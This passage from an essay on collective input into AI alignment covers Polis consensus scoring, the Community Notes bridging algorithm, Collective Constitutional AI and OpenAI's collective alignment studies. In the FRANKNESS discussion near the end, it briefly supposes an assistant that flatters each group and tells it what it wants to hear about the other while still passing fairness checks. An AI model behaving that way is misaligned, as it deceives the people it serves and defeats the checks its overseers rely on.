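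$$\text{GAC}(s) = \prod_{g} P(\text{agree} \mid g, s)$$

A statement can win with lower average support. Suppose group A has 60% of the participants and group B has 40%:

| Statement | Agreement in A | Agreement in B | Average agreement | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 99% | 72% | 88.2% | 0.71 |
| Second | 86% | 86% | 86.0% | 0.74 |

The second statement wins because the first has weaker support in B, which gives it a lower product. This rule resembles Nash welfare, with the groups weighted equally and agreement used in place of utility. It therefore ignores how strongly people hold their preferences, and its result depends on where the group boundaries lie. If the software split A into two groups with identical votes, A's agreement rate would enter the product twice, and the first statement would win by 0.71 to 0.64.

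The method of grouping therefore matters. In *It Takes Three to Converse*, Gelauff (2026) analysed 119 Polis conversations, each with at least 100 participants, totalling nearly 6.9 million votes. Polis can report only two to five groups, regardless of how opinions are distributed. It also builds each new grouping from the previous one, so the final groups depend on how the conversation unfolded, and nobody can reproduce them from the votes alone. Yet press reports and researchers tend to present the number of groups as a discovery about the public. Gelauff advises organisers to run their own analysis once voting closes.

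Gelauff also cites a 2024 randomised trial by Venkat, which showed summaries produced by different methods to a nationally representative sample. Participants felt better represented by the summary from a computational social choice method than by the Polis summary. The trial comes closer to testing acceptance than a consensus score does, because it asked people how they felt about the result.

### Bridging in Community Notes

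Community Notes, on the social network X (formerly Twitter), lets users write corrective notes on misleading posts and rate each other's notes. A note becomes public only if raters who usually disagree both find it helpful. Systems that look for such agreement are called bridging algorithms. Meta modelled its own programme on X's, according to *Community Notes* (2025).

The software doesn't ask anyone's politics. It infers who tends to disagree from past ratings, by fitting a model that predicts the rating of note n by user u:

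$$\hat r(u,n) = \mu + i_u + i_n + f_u f_n$$

"Helpful" counts as 1, "somewhat helpful" as 0.5 and "not helpful" as 0. The constant μ is a baseline for all ratings, and i_u measures how generous the rater is. The factors f_u and f_n place raters and notes on a line, and their product raises the predicted rating when both are on the same side. The remaining term, i_n, is the note's appeal regardless of viewpoint. Under the basic rule given in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (2025), the system publishes a note if i_n is above 0.4 and f_n is between −0.5 and 0.5.

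For example, suppose 70% of raters are at +1 on the line and 30% are at −1, μ is 0.1 and i_u is zero for everyone. One note is rated helpful by 90% of the larger side and nobody on the smaller side, which is 63% of all raters. The best fit gives it an i_n of 0.35, and the software does not publish it. Another note is rated helpful by 60% of each side. Its i_n is 0.5, and the software publishes it even though only 60% of all raters find it helpful.

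X replaced majority rule with this method on 28 February 2022. *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026) compares the eight months before the change with the seven months after it and concludes that the change reduced polarization. A before-and-after comparison can't exclude other causes, and Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, four days before the change, surely affected what people were writing notes about. Other researchers have found that published notes reduce resharing of the posts they correct. But only about 10% of notes get published, and collecting enough ratings takes time.

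A more basic criticism is that the underlying model places raters on a single line. In *Two Fault Lines*, Andreou and Sirivianos (2026) refitted it to 212.9 million ratings of 2.33 million notes and added a second dimension. The first dimension corresponded to left and right. They interpret the second as trust in institutions, and adding it improved predictions of ratings that the model hadn't been fitted to. Among notes that had at least 100 ratings and barely divided raters politically, X had published 71.5% of those that also divided raters little on the second dimension, but only 11.7% of those that divided them most.

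Some of the unpublished notes may have been less helpful, and Andreou and Sirivianos leave open whether X should publish them. But the one-dimensional model gives these notes a low score without showing that people at one end of the second dimension support them. It can also miss agreement between two people who share a political position but differ in how much they trust public health agencies. A developer who checks only for agreement between left and right could miss the same patterns.

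Bridging doesn't necessarily protect minorities either. Andreou and Sirivianos cite simulations by Truong and others in which the algorithm suppressed many helpful notes and small coordinated groups could influence which notes appeared. They also cite an argument by Alimohammadi and others that moderation by consensus pressures minority raters to follow the majority. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti studied 13 countries and found that the system doesn't moderate enough polarising content around elections, when corrections might matter most.

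When groups disagree, both systems can leave a note or a statement out, but an assistant usually has to do something. In YES OR NO, all of the majority support the jokes and none of the minority do, so writing them and declining both have a consensus score of zero. Keeping the present behaviour would favour one side, as with the vetoes discussed earlier.

### A constitution written by the public

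Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, made the most direct use of Polis in training a model. For *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,002 American adults, chosen to resemble the population by age, gender, income and geography, and screened out people who had never heard of generative AI. Participants started with 21 example statements about how a chatbot should behave, proposed 1,127 of their own and cast 38,252 votes. Moderators removed duplicates and unusable entries, which left 275 statements.

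Polis sorted participants into two opinion groups, one nearly twice the size of the other. The researchers ranked the statements by group-informed consensus and kept the highest-ranked ones until they had 95 distinct ideas, the number in Anthropic's existing constitution. With the resulting cut-off of 0.723, the second statement in the earlier table would have entered the constitution, but the more popular first statement would not. The researchers then reworded the chosen statements as instructions for comparing answers and trained two models that differed only in which constitution they used.

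About half of the concepts in the two constitutions overlapped. The public's version put more emphasis on objectivity and on access for people with disabilities. The model trained on it did about as well as the other model in language and mathematics, and showed less bias in all nine social categories tested. It represented each American political group's opinions less well, by 2 to 3 percentage points, probably because it declined more political questions. The balance between groups was unchanged, so a developer who looked only at the gaps between groups would have missed the small loss for every group.

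Participants mostly agreed. The average consensus score was 0.64, and half the statements scored at least 0.70. The method left out statements on which they disagreed. Huang and colleagues also left the model to resolve conflicts between accepted principles, and they had no direct measure of how closely it followed the constitution.

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the process is still a kind of majority rule, because most participants chose the principles that govern everyone. Multiplying the groups' agreement rates gives a large dissenting group more power than a simple majority vote would, but the objection holds for minorities too small to form their own group. Suppose 5% of participants oppose a statement, everyone else supports it, and the software has placed all the opponents in a group that contains 40% of participants. That group's agreement rate is 87.5% and every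 other group's is 100%, so the statement scores 0.875 and easily passes.

### OpenAI's collective alignment and its successors

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) compared people's preferences with the company's Model Spec, a document describing how its models should behave, rather than asking the public to write principles. About 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked four possible answers to each of 5 to 20 prompts on sensitive subjects and explained their choices. A model then ranked the same answers according to the Spec. It agreed with participants about 80% of the time, and the disagreements were concentrated on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

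An average agreement of 80% doesn't show that everyone was fairly satisfied. Each person might have agreed with four out of five rankings, or a fifth of the people might have disagreed with nearly all of them. The ranking model had also already been trained on human preferences, which may have raised the agreement.

Researchers and a reasoning model turned the disagreements into proposed changes, and OpenAI's internal reviewers adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest. The exercise focused on preferences that people shared and left disagreement among participants to later research. OpenAI acknowledges that it didn't take the final proposals back to the participants.

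In a follow-up, *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) released the criteria the same participants had used to judge the answers. For each prompt, people rated six criteria from −10 ("avoid this") to 10 ("do this") and could add their own. The full dataset has about 15,000 criteria for 986 prompts, including some that contradict each other. For a question about polygyny in rural Senegal, one criterion is to avoid moral or religious commentary and another is to include relevant Islamic context. A shorter version keeps at most four highly rated, compatible criteria per prompt, and Hitzig and colleagues warn that it often reflects the dominant views among participants.

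To score an answer with the full set of criteria, they add up the weights of those it satisfies. Each criterion's weight is its average rating times the fourth root of the number of people who rated it. If ten people rate a criterion 10 and ten rate it −10, its weight is zero, the same as if everyone were indifferent. A single enthusiast can also outweigh a larger group, since a criterion that only its author rated, at 10, contributes 10, while one that sixteen people rated 4 on average contributes 8. In a new test with 982 people, including 297 who hadn't taken part before, people preferred the higher-scoring answer a little over 60% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

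Public input is still only part of how companies decide. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* said the company was investing in collective alignment. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) is the document Anthropic now uses to shape its models. Its acknowledgements mention colleagues and external reviewers but no public vote. By contrast, an industry forum described by Stanford FSI put questions about AI agents to nationally representative samples in the United States and India. The forum sought informed opinions rather than first reactions, so it gave participants vetted briefing materials and the chance to hear from experts.

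These exercises differ most in who makes the final decision. *Democratic AI is Possible. The Democracy Levels* (2024) proposes a scale for comparing them. Bachmann and colleagues describe the scale as running from minimal consultation to substantive collective control. OpenAI's exercise belongs nearer the consultation end, because OpenAI's own reviewers decided which proposals to adopt.

### Fair process instead of satisfied preferences

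Some philosophers think that preference satisfaction is the wrong test. Iason Gabriel argued in earlier work, which Huang and colleagues summarise, that developers should look for principles that people widely regard as fair, rather than for the true moral theory. A process that gives nobody an arbitrary advantage can produce such principles, and people may accept its results even when they would have preferred others. Gabriel and Geoff Keeling developed this view in 2025, arguing that developers owe a justification to the people an AI system affects, who disagree about what is valuable, and that principles from a fair process can provide one.

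Tan Zhi-Xuan and coauthors reach a related conclusion in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*. They doubt that preferences adequately represent people's values, and want AI systems to meet standards suited to their social roles, such as general-purpose assistant. The people affected would negotiate those standards. Both views are close to contractualism, the tradition in moral philosophy that judges rules by whether people could justify them to one another.

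In FRANKNESS, a developer could adopt the principle that patients decide how much they hear. Someone in group B who wants survival figures immediately would have to ask for them, which the checks would record as a small loss. That person still has a reason to accept the principle, because it would protect them if they ever preferred not to know. Conversely, an assistant that flattered each group and told it what it wanted to hear about the other might pass all four checks, although few people would defend that behaviour if they knew about it.

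But people also disagree about principles. Halpern and colleagues observe that a constitution is itself made by aggregating preferences over principles, and that someone still has to use discretion when those principles conflict. If a democratic council sets the weights, as Bachmann and colleagues suggest, its members will need their own voting rule.

People who disagree about an outcome may still find it easier to agree on a procedure for deciding it. Those who don't know which future disputes they will lose have a reason to choose a rule that treats losers decently. That reason is weaker for a permanent majority, which can expect to win under almost any rule, and a small religious community may already know that it will usually be outvoted. To measure how much agreement there is on the procedure, a developer can ask people to approve it before they see its results, and then ask those who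 lost whether they still accept it.
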